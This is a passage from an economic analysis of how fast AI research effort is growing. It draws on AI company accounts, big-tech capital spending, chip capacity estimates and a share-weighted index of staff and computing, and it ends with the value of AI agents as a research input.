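| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 9.9 |

Computing costs were 3.8 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and 4.8 times as high in the third quarter. Estimating research spending from these figures requires subtracting the cost of computing used to serve customers.

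Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates Anthropic's R&D spending on computing by subtraction. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The same calculation gives $1.20 billion for the first half of 2025, so this spending grew 4.9-fold in a year. The cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, even though revenue grew 14-fold.

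Tom's Hardware puts the rise in research and development as a whole at about five times. The other published figures allow a rough check:

1. Operating expenses in the first half of 2026 were about $17.0 billion.
2. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, and partner fees and marketing took about 19 per cent of revenue, or $3.1 billion.
3. Everything else, including research and administration, therefore cost about $11.5 billion.
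4. Research expense should lie somewhere between the $5.9 billion of computing, which excludes pay, and that $11.5 billion.

The same steps give a range of $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion for the first half of 2025. The bottom of the range grew 4.9-fold and the top 5.4-fold, so fivefold growth is plausible. The ranges are wide, though, and growth could have been much higher or lower if research spending moved from one end of the range to the other.

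Anthropic's research spending grew fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That is twice OpenAI's rate, but OpenAI's figures compare 2025 with 2024. Anthropic's research spending grew about twice as fast as its headcount, because most of the new money went on computing.

### The third quarter of 2026

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss. CNN Chile attributes this mainly to two items, both of which make the accounts harder to use as a measure of research.

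The larger was $5 billion of computing that Anthropic rented on short contracts, at a much higher price than it pays under its long ones. If the price was 50% higher, the $5 billion bought computing that would normally cost $3.3 billion. The whole quarter's computing would then have cost $8.2 billion at the usual prices, and the growth on a year earlier would be 4.0-fold instead of 4.8-fold. The actual premium isn't public.

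The other item was $2 billion in non-cash charges for the company's donation programme. These add to operating expenses without adding to research.

The filing's largest numbers are commitments to buy computing. The Korea Times, working from a draft, reported that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing and similar obligations in the coming year. That can hardly be a single year's spending, since the company spent about $22 billion on computing in the twelve months to September. CNN Chile, citing the amended filing, reported total commitments of $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. If Anthropic pays the $69.8 billion on schedule and uses all the capacity, its computing bill will roughly triple again, but the commitments don't show how much of the capacity will go to research.

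### Why two companies' research lines may differ

Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't disclose how it divides them between training, research and serving customers. Any company with a shared pool has to choose how to allocate the cost. Suppose a company rents $10 billion of chips and uses them 40 per cent of the time to serve customers and 40 per cent of the time for research, leaving them idle for the rest. If it charges idle time to research, its research expense includes $6 billion of computing. If it splits idle time in proportion to use, the figure is $5 billion.

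The cost of serving free users is similarly hard to classify. A company can reasonably count it as marketing, as a cost of its product or, if it learns from their conversations, as partly research. The choice matters most at companies with many free users, such as OpenAI, where only about 50 million of more than 900 million weekly users pay, according to Jacobs's figures.

Anthropic also uses AI for its own work. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Headcounts omit this work, while the accounts include it at the price Anthropic pays for the chips. But the estimate of $5.93 billion also includes internal use by sales and finance teams, which is not research.

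Accounting standards also differ between countries. International standards, which many companies outside the United States use, require a firm to treat development spending as an asset once a project passes certain tests, such as being technically feasible and likely to earn money. The firm then spreads the cost over later years. A company that did this with a large training run would report less research expense in the year of the run than an American company doing the same work.

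### Experiments and final training runs

Even an accurate research line in a company's accounts would not show what the computing was used for. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that about 90 per cent of this went to work other than the final training runs of the models it released. On that estimate, the other $2.8 billion or so of OpenAI's $7.81 billion research line would have covered pay and other costs.

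Epoch AI calculated its figure for experimental compute by subtracting the estimated cost of the final runs from the total, so the figure includes small trial runs, failed runs and the training of models that OpenAI never released. The result is not very sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the final runs cost $1 billion instead of $0.5 billion, other work would still account for 80 per cent of the total. The final runs would need to have cost five times the estimate to account for half.

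Denain and Wu (2026) looked at the same question using figures from Chinese companies' filings and also found that final runs made up a minority of research computing. That makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to OpenAI, although the Chinese companies are much smaller.

Most public data on AI computing describe the final training runs of released models, because outsiders can estimate the computing used in those runs from a model's size and the chips it was trained on. If final runs take only a tenth of research computing, their growth is a poor guide to growth in the other nine-tenths. For example, if a laboratory's spending on research computing tripled from $5 billion to $15 billion while its spending on final runs rose from $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion, final runs would have grown fivefold and experiments only 2.8-fold, from $4.5 billion to $12.5 billion. Experiments could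 also grow faster than final runs if a company released smaller models and ran more experiments.

If vision teams in the 2010s split their computing as OpenAI did in 2024, the final training runs that Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson recorded were only about a tenth of the total. Trials probably took a smaller share of computing when models were cheap to train, though.

### The American survey of business research

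Google, Microsoft and Meta publish their research expense every quarter, but each gives one figure for the whole company. Google's includes work on search, phones and self-driving cars. Outsiders need the company's own estimate to know how much of the total is for AI.

NCSES, the United States government statistics office whose survey also covers chip makers, asks companies how much research they carried out and what share of it they devoted to AI. Multiplying the two figures for each company and adding up the results gives a national total for AI research. Because the answers are confidential, companies can report a split that they would not show to competitors.

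The accuracy of the total depends on how each company decides what share to report. Most accounting systems sort spending by department or project, so whoever fills in the form has to judge which projects count as AI. One company might count a team that improves search results with machine learning as AI research, while another counts it as software research. Companies can also label more of their work as AI without changing the work itself. If a company with a steady $10 billion research budget reports 20 per cent as AI one year and 30 per cent the next, its AI research appears to have grown by half. Quid's keyword search for AI companies has the same weakness.

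The survey is also limited to research performed inside the United States, while OpenAI's $19.18 billion covers the whole company, including its foreign offices. Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts to the survey total would count most of their research twice.

The delay is a worse problem for anyone studying AI. NCSES published its chip figures for 2021 in 2024. In an industry whose research spending grows by 6 per cent a year, a three-year-old figure is only about 16 per cent too low. If AI research spending grows 2.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, a three-year-old figure is too low by a factor of almost 16. The 2021 figures describe American business research before the release of ChatGPT, when far less of the money went on computing.

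### Government spending on AI research

Governments were once among the main funders of AI research, through universities and defence agencies. Stanford HAI counted $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. OpenAI spent 11 times that yearly average on research in 2025.

Much of the $20.4 billion didn't pay for research. Grants mostly fund research, but a contract may buy a finished product, such as software that sorts satellite images for the army. Agencies also often award several years' money at once, so the total awarded can jump in a year when the amount of research hardly changes. Public counts leave out secret military work.

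In budget documents, the amount a president requests for AI research, the amount Congress approves and the amount agencies spend can all differ, so a growth rate that compares one year's spending with the next year's request can be misleading. Agencies also decide for themselves which programmes to label as AI.

Leaving out public money makes little difference to growth today, because governments spend so much less than companies. It matters more for a series that starts early. As an invented example, suppose companies spent $1 billion on AI research in 2015 and $50 billion ten years later, while government spending rose from $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Company spending grew 50-fold, but the total grew only 21-fold, from $2.5 billion to $53 billion. Including public money therefore lowers the yearly growth multiple from 1.48 to 1.36.

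A public grant to a university goes largely to students and postdoctoral researchers, who earn far less than staff at AI companies, so each dollar pays for more hours of work and much less computing than a dollar those companies spend.

### The best source, and its short history

For the companies that train the most advanced models, audited research expense is the best available measure of research effort. It covers both labour and computing, counts money when the company uses it, and in principle leaves out the cost of serving customers. Neither investment totals nor headcounts do all of this. The official survey covers more of the field, including companies that publish no AI figure, but its results come out too late to track recent growth.

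The available accounts of AI companies cover only a short period. Bloom and colleagues could follow chip research from 1971 because the main chip firms were already listed on stock exchanges and published their accounts every year. OpenAI's leaked figures cover two years, so they give only one annual growth rate. Anthropic's prospectus allows comparisons between 2025 and 2026, when the company was growing unusually fast.

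Some older figures exist, such as the DeepMind and OpenAI staff costs that Whitfill and Wu used, but combining them with the newer figures would mix staff costs with total research expense. For example, a laboratory might spend $100 million on staff and $100 million on computing in one year, then double both the next. If the first year's record shows only staff costs and the second year's shows everything, research spending would appear to have quadrupled when it had only doubled.

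The history of published results will get longer, at least for Anthropic, which as a listed company has to report every quarter. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale, according to Tom's Hardware, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said the sale won't take place in 2026.

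## Capital expenditure and computing power as research inputs

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so the cost of buying the chips appears in other companies' accounts. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025 on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Researchers share this equipment with paying customers, and it is used for years after it is bought. The number of AI chips in operation is therefore a closer measure of research input than spending is. Growth rates in this section are ordinary yearly percentages or multiples.

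### What four companies spend

Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists capital expenditure of $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) reported $72.2 billion for 2025, up from $39.2 billion in 2024. Amazon's spending rose from $77.7 billion to $128.3 billion over the same period.

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figures in the table are the four-company totals minus the other three companies' spending. The 2025 total comes from the Financial Times. The 2024 total is calculated from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), an analyst's tally that puts spending in the third quarter of 2026 at just over $210 billion, or 84 per cent of the 2024 total. The figures for planned 2026 spending also come from Fitzgerald and date from after the third-quarter results.

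| Company | 2024, $bn | 2025, $bn | 2026 plan, $bn | Rise in 2025 | Planned rise in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.7 | 128.3 | about 220 | 65% | 71% |
| Microsoft | about 80 | about 118 | about 170 | roughly 50% | 44% |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195–205 | 74% | 119% |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 | 84% | 94% |
| Total | about 250 | about 410 | 720–740 | 64% | 78% |

The last column uses the midpoint of each range. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total range. The total has changed little since the first-quarter results, when the companies planned to spend about $725 billion.

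Sources define capital expenditure slightly differently. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report, puts the four companies' purchases at $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 93 per cent from $257.4 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's total for the same nine months is more than $515 billion, probably because it includes finance leases, which accountants treat as purchases. Comparing Fitzgerald's 2026 figure with the Turkish report's 2025 figure would give a rise of 100 per cent instead of 93 per cent.

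SpaceX is also a large buyer, alongside the four companies. It planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

### The AI Index's figure for Google

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index states that Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, but Alphabet's own figure is $91.4 billion. The AI Index also states that Google and Amazon spent the most that year, although Microsoft almost certainly spent more than Google.

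The cause of the error is unclear. The writer may have misread a forecast or a combined total as Google's spending in 2025, since the chart beside the statement covers five companies and its axis extends to 2026. Alphabet's capital expenditure and its research expense of $61.1 billion also happen to add up to $152.5 billion.

The $150 billion figure would make Alphabet's spending growth appear to slow from 186 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in 2026, when it is actually rising from 74 per cent to about 119 per cent.

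### Why capital expenditure is not research spending

Most of this equipment serves customers. According to a summary by the investor site MarketBeat, Alphabet's managers said in February 2026 that the year's spending would provide computing for Google DeepMind, search and advertising, cloud customers and "Other Bets", which includes the self-driving car company Waymo. Of these four, only DeepMind mainly does AI research. Alphabet's capital expenditure also includes offices.

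Amazon's capital expenditure includes warehouses. When the company announced its original 2026 plan of about $200 billion, it cited opportunities including AI, chips, robotics and satellites. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion total, or 65 per cent, although Fitzgerald's text gives the share as more than 73 per cent. Part of the growth in the total came from outside AWS, where spending was about 2.6 times its level a year earlier, while AWS's own spending had doubled. AWS itself runs ordinary websites and databases as well as AI.

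Equipment also takes time to come into use. Alphabet says that months or years can pass between buying an asset and putting it into service, because it has to acquire land and put up a building before it can install servers. Some of the money spent in 2026 will therefore add nothing to research until 2027 or later.

Once the equipment is running, the company records part of its cost as research expense through depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and ageing. Depreciation accounted for $2.4 billion of the $11.8 billion rise in Alphabet's research expense in 2025. Adding capital expenditure to research expense would count those machines twice, once when Alphabet buys them and again as researchers use them.

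Capital expenditure can also leave out equipment. Meta owns a fifth of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are ready. Meta's capital expenditure won't include the roughly $33 billion that its partners pay.

### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

Company accounts spread the price of equipment over its working life, which makes it comparable with a year's research spending. If a company pays $30 billion for servers that last six years, the yearly cost is $5 billion. If researchers use the servers 40 per cent of the time, research accounts for $2 billion of that, one-fifteenth of the purchase price. Electricity, buildings and maintenance add to the yearly cost.

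Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure. About 65 per cent went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35 per cent on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

1. Servers and networking cost about $33.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year.
2. Data centres cost about $18 billion. That is $2.6 billion a year if they all last seven years and $0.5 billion if they last 40.
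3. The quarter's purchases therefore add between $6 billion and $8.1 billion to yearly costs, or 12 to 16 per cent of what Alphabet paid.

Yearly costs also grow more slowly than purchases when purchases have recently sped up. If a company has bought $6 billion of servers every year for six years, its yearly cost is $6 billion. If it then buys $12 billion, the cost rises only to $7 billion, because only one of the six years' purchases it covers has changed. The companies' accounts show the same lag. In 2025, Alphabet's capital expenditure rose 74 per cent and its depreciation 38 per cent, while Meta's capital expenditure rose 84 per cent and its depreciation 20 per cent.

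Spreading the price of new chips evenly over their useful life may understate what they cost to use. If newer servers do the same work for 30 per cent less each year, a $30 billion purchase is worth at most $21 billion after twelve months. The owner has lost at least $9 billion, but the accounts show a loss of $5 billion. Most machines in a fast-growing fleet are new, so this error would affect most of the fleet.

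A shortage of computing power has the opposite effect, because old chips keep their value when customers can't get new ones. The high price Anthropic paid for short contracts in the third quarter of 2026 suggests this was happening.

### Rented capacity counted twice

Spending by AI companies and cloud companies overlaps. Stanford HAI notes that AI companies' computing spending goes largely to renting cloud capacity, and that cloud companies finance the infrastructure they lease out.

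Suppose a cloud company buys $6 billion of servers and rents them to an AI laboratory for $1.5 billion a year for six years. Adding the cloud company's capital expenditure to the laboratory's rent gives $15 billion, but this counts the servers twice. The laboratory's $9 billion in rent already covers the servers, along with the cloud company's electricity, other costs and profit.

OpenAI paid Microsoft about $16.7 billion in 2025. Adding this to Microsoft's capital expenditure of about $118 billion would count some machines twice, though not dollar for dollar, because part of the 2025 rent was for machines Microsoft had bought earlier. The overlap is likely to grow. Amazon says OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, through AWS.

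Some money could be counted three times. Amazon invested $2.7 billion in Anthropic in 2025, and Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon. The same money can appear in Stanford's deal totals as an investment, in Anthropic's computing bill as rent, and in Amazon's capital expenditure when Amazon uses the rent to buy servers.

Rent paid for computing is the right measure of a laboratory's research effort, while capital expenditure or a count of chips is a better measure of the total supply of computing. Because Google owns its chips, a comparison between OpenAI and Google DeepMind has to include a yearly charge, similar to rent, for the chips DeepMind's researchers use. Otherwise, DeepMind will appear to do its research with hardly any computing.

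### The growth of AI chip capacity

Counting chips avoids most of these accounting problems. Josh You and colleagues (2026) estimate that the world's total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. The four companies' capital expenditure grew only 1.6-fold in 2025.

Two changes can explain most of the gap between growth in capital expenditure and growth in computing power: a larger share of the spending goes to AI chips rather than to land, buildings and warehouses, and the price of computing falls. In an invented example, a company's capital expenditure rises from $100 billion to $164 billion in a year, and the part spent on AI chips rises from $30 billion to $75 billion, or 2.5-fold. If the price of a given amount of computing falls by a quarter over the same year, the company gets 2.5/0.75, or about 3.3, times as much new computing as the year before.

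At this rate of growth, how long chips last has little effect on total computing capacity. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and no chips are scrapped, about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old at the end of each year. Scrapping all chips more than three years old would remove less than 3 per cent.

The total still covers every use of the chips, which can be used to answer customers' questions as well as to develop AI. Cunningham and colleagues divide the compute used in AI development into three kinds: experimental compute for testing new ideas, inference compute for running AI models that do research work, and training compute for producing the next model. In their model, the first two improve algorithms, while training compute directly affects the AI model's capabilities.

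Growth in chip capacity matches growth in research computing only if the share of capacity used for research stays the same. If capacity grew 3.3-fold in a year while that share fell from 50 to 40 per cent, research computing would grow 2.6-fold. OpenAI spent most of its computing budget on research in 2024, but its share can't be used to estimate that of a cloud company that rents most of its chips to others. Cunningham and colleagues list how laboratories divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

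### Training costs and falling prices

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of a yearly cost to individual models. They estimated how much of the hardware's value each training run used up and added the cost of electricity. They also priced the same runs at cloud rental rates, and for a few prominent models they added the pay of the staff who developed them. The cost of the most expensive runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If that continues, the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

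For the models with staff estimates, which include GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost, including share awards. Energy accounted for 2 to 6 per cent, and hardware for nearly all the rest. According to OpenAI's accounts for 2025, payments to Microsoft left at most 45 per cent of its research expense for staff, which is consistent with all but the top of that staff range. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's research expense also covers experiments and models that it never released.

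Spending on training runs has grown more slowly than the computing they use. Douglas and Verstyuk cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading models grew fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022. If its cost grew 2.4-fold a year, the cost per unit of computing fell by 40 per cent a year. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but even a 20 per cent annual fall would greatly reduce the unit cost over several years.

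| Yearly fall in the price of computing | Growth in quantity if spending grows 2.4-fold | Quantity after three years, compared with spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | the same |
| 20% | 3.0-fold | 2.0 times as large |
| 40% | 4.0-fold | 4.6 times as large |

The table covers only computing. Staff costs need the opposite correction, because wages rise.

### Whether companies can keep paying

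The 2026 growth rate will be hard to sustain from the companies' own income. In the first nine months of the year, the four companies' purchases of $496.7 billion used almost all of their $498 billion in cash from operations. Purchases had risen 93 per cent in a year, and cash from operations 24 per cent. If both grew at the same rates for another year, purchases would exceed cash from operations by about $340 billion over nine months, and the companies would have to cover the difference from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares.

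Alphabet and Meta have already begun to raise money. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Neither company bought back any of its own shares in the first nine months of 2026, after the two spent more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be a record, but only 37 per cent more than in 2026, about half the growth rate planned for this year. The amount of computing they buy could grow faster than their spending. If the price of computing fell by a quarter and chips' share of spending stayed the same, they would buy about 1.8 times as much computing in 2027 as in 2026.

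## Combining people and computing into one growth rate

Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. Forecasting AI progress requires a single growth rate for research effort, so forecasters must decide how much weight to give each input. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of research spending. With plausible figures, this method implies that research effort grows roughly threefold a year.

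### Why spending shares are the right weights

If a laboratory spends $30 million a year on researchers and $70 million on computing, one per cent more researchers would cost it $0.3 million and one per cent more computing $0.7 million. If it has divided its budget well, the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort, because otherwise it could do better by moving money from one to the other. One per cent more computing must therefore add 7/3 as much effort as one per cent more researchers. If one per cent more of both adds one per cent to total effort, researchers account for 0.3 of that and computing for 0.7, which are their shares of the budget.

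Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. A firm that reaches a given research effort *R* at the lowest cost buys each input *X* up to the point where its price *p* equals μ(∂*R*/∂*X*), where μ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Multiplying by the quantity bought gives the spending on each input, and adding up all the inputs gives total spending:

$$p_iX_i = \mu X_i\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j p_jX_j = \mu R$$

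The second equation assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles effort. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the input's share of spending, *S*:

$$S_i = \frac{X_i}{R}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

The right side is the percentage rise in effort from one per cent more of that input. Adding up the contributions of all inputs gives the growth of effort, with every growth rate *g* in logarithmic form:

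$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\,g_i$$

There is also a route through spending. Total spending is the sum of each input's price times its quantity, so it grows either because prices rise or because the firm buys more. Growth in spending therefore equals the share-weighted growth of prices plus the share-weighted growth of quantities. The second part is *g_R*, so

$$g_R = g_{\text{spending}} - g_{\text{prices}}$$

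The two methods must agree for one firm over one period if the data are complete. The first requires counts of people and chips, and the second requires company accounts and a price index.

The index covers human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute for research. It leaves out final training runs, which don't count as research in this model.

### What the derivation assumes

Constant returns is the weaker of the two assumptions, because research effort has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues can therefore choose a scale on which doubling the inputs doubles effort. If doubled effort produces less than twice the progress, the exponent λ in the law of motion accounts for it.

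The assumption that firms minimise costs is less certain. A laboratory that can't get enough chips would value another chip-hour at more than its price, so the spending share would understate how much computing matters. If a laboratory spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on chips that are worth twice what it pays, the correct weight on staff is one-fifth instead of one-third. Hiring is also slow, and companies commit to computing contracts years ahead. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the shares still reflect what the firm's managers believe about the value of each input.

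Some evidence suggests that laboratories move computing quickly to its next best use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), new security rules in August cut the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. This shows that the company could move computing between projects, but it is little evidence of whether the company had the right balance between computing and staff.

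Shares also change over a year. If a laboratory spends equal amounts on staff and chips, then doubles its staff at the same pay and buys four times as much computing at a price 25 per cent lower, the staff share falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Effort grows 2.8-fold when calculated with the opening share and 3.0-fold with the closing share. The usual solution is to average the two shares.

### The route through staff and computing

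If staff doubles, computing grows 3.3-fold and staff takes a third of spending, the calculation is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3.3 = 0.231 + 0.796 = 1.027$$

The exponential of 1.027 is 2.8, so effort grows 2.8-fold a year.

The one-third share comes from Cottier and colleagues' estimates of what it cost to develop particular models. Company accounts suggest a slightly lower share. Epoch AI took figures from the prospectuses of two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, so staff made up 25 per cent of the combined amount. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, which makes its staff share 28 per cent. Those staff figures include salespeople and administrators, so the share for researchers must be lower. However, both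 companies are far smaller than OpenAI and pay Chinese salaries.

The table shows how the result changes with each figure.

| Staff growth | Computing growth | Staff share | Growth in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 1/3 | 2.8-fold |
| 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 1/4 | 2.9-fold |
| 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 1/2 | 2.6-fold |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold | 1/3 | 3.2-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 1/3 | 2.5-fold |
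| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 1/3 | 2.4-fold |
| 2-fold | 5-fold | 1/3 | 3.7-fold |

The staff share makes little difference to the combined rate because the two inputs grow at fairly similar rates. Growth in research computing matters most but has the weakest support. The 3.3-fold rate covers all AI chips in the world, including those that serve customers, and some laboratories are expanding faster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If each unit of computing costs 30 per cent less than a year earlier, OpenAI could buy about 4.3 times as much, though for customers as well as research.

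### The route through spending

OpenAI's research expense rose 2.46-fold between 2024 and 2025. If its input prices fell by 20 per cent, effort grew by 2.46/0.8, or 3.1-fold.

No published index gives that 20 per cent, so it has to come from separate assumptions about pay and computing prices. If staff account for one-third of spending, a 5 per cent rise in pay and a 30 per cent fall in computing prices lower the combined price by 20 per cent. The next table applies other combinations to OpenAI's spending.

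| Yearly change in the price of computing | Growth in effort if pay rises 5% | Growth in effort if pay rises 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| −20% | 2.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
| −30% | 3.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| −40% | 3.4-fold | 3.2-fold |

Both prices are hard to measure. The index should include higher pay for the same skills but not the cost of hiring better researchers, and laboratories may not pay the published rates for computing. Erdil and colleagues warn that converting spending into real inputs gets harder as a field's spending grows, because the spending pushes up prices.

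OpenAI's expense also includes the final training runs that the index leaves out. Epoch AI estimated that these runs accounted for about $0.5 billion of the $7.81 billion in 2024. If they grew fivefold in 2025, the rest of the expense rose 2.3-fold instead of 2.46-fold, and effort grew about 2.9-fold.

The two estimates, 2.8 and 3.1, are close, but they only weakly confirm each other because they cover different companies and a different choice of price index could have given 2.4 or 3.4.

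### Threefold growth and a return of one

Cunningham and colleagues settle on threefold growth for the combined inputs. They take staff growth at the top of the two- to threefold range and round chip growth down from 3.3 to 3. Because both inputs then grow at the same rate, the weighted average is threefold whatever their shares are, so they don't need to estimate the shares.

For output they use an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard falls to a third each year, so algorithms also improve threefold. The return to research is then ln 3/ln 3 = 1. A return of 2.8-fold or 3.1-fold effort would be 1.07 or 0.98, which is hardly different. Other estimates of algorithmic progress make a much bigger difference:

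| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What it covers | Return, if effort grows 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

(Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.)

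Dividing the two growth rates also assumes steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for the past but don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development.

They use the return to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when the logarithm of its training compute rises by one. With a return of one, acceleration would require each extra point to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

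Anthropic's engineers reported that one of its 2026 models made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, that is a gain of 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain of 9 per cent would be enough only if research effort were growing no faster than about 1.9-fold a year, which is below every estimate in the tables above. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, however, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the conclusion depends on how much the engineers overstated their productivity. METR (2026), the research organisation where Cunningham works, describes the calibration as very loose.

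### AI systems as a third input

The threefold figure leaves out research that AI systems do. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on it. They assume it was a small share of spending when the estimates of algorithmic progress were made, and expect the share to be larger now. In its July product announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding tools rose 100-fold in six months.

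A 100-fold rise sounds as if it must change the result, even from a tiny base. If AI work now takes 5 per cent of research spending and staff a third, experiments take the remaining 62 per cent. Research computing as a whole grew 3.3-fold over the year and the AI share of it grew 100-fold, so computing for AI work grew 330-fold. Adding it to the index gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 + 0.617\ln 3.3 + 0.05\ln 330 = 1.257$$

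or 3.5-fold growth instead of 2.8-fold.

That is too high, partly because the 5 per cent weight applies only at the end of the year. At the beginning of the year it was a hundredth of that, so most of the 330-fold growth took place when AI work had little weight. The calculation also lets experiments grow 3.3-fold, ignoring the computing that coding agents take from them. If a laboratory's research computing rises from 100 units to 330 in a year and coding agents use 25 of the 330, experiments get 305. Total computing still grows 3.3-fold, so the index grows 2.8-fold however the laboratory divides its chips, as long as a chip-hour costs the same for either purpose.

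If the chips for AI work came on top of a 3.3-fold rise in experiments, effort would grow 2.9-fold. The yearly rate measured at the end of the six months would be higher, but it couldn't last, because a share growing 100-fold every six months would go from 5 per cent of the budget to all of it in about four months.

Cunningham and colleagues infer from the 100-fold rise that effort is now growing much faster than threefold. That would be right if AI work already took a large share of spending, or if OpenAI's research computing were growing much faster than the world's chips, but the 100-fold rise alone doesn't establish either.

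OpenAI's later figures give a rough idea of the share. In mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 a day of AI work, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, because the top tenth adds at least $700 and the next 40 per cent at least $240. Over 250 working days that is $235,000 a person, or about $700 million for an organisation of 3,000 people, which would be 3.7 per cent of OpenAI's research expense in 2025. A share of a few per cent is plausible, although the headcount of 3,000 is invented, the true average could be well above the minimum, and the chips cost OpenAI less than it charges customers.

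The spending is also very recent. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) read the values off OpenAI's chart and puts the median at close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the rise may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

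### What the AI work is worth

Computing time is a poor measure of how much research an AI system does. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, but an agent's day isn't equivalent to a researcher's. Someone had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, when the company began counting. The company notes that they also had far more computing, so the agents may not be the cause.

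Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of whether extra spending on agents keeps producing gains. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed gained. Agents found their first improvements for less, but found almost no more after a few thousand dollars. The agent results come from a single run. If they are typical, a laboratory that increases its agents' computing 100-fold gets much less than 100 times the research, and the last dollar spent on agents may be worth less than the last dollar spent on staff. The agents' share of spending would then overstate their contribution.

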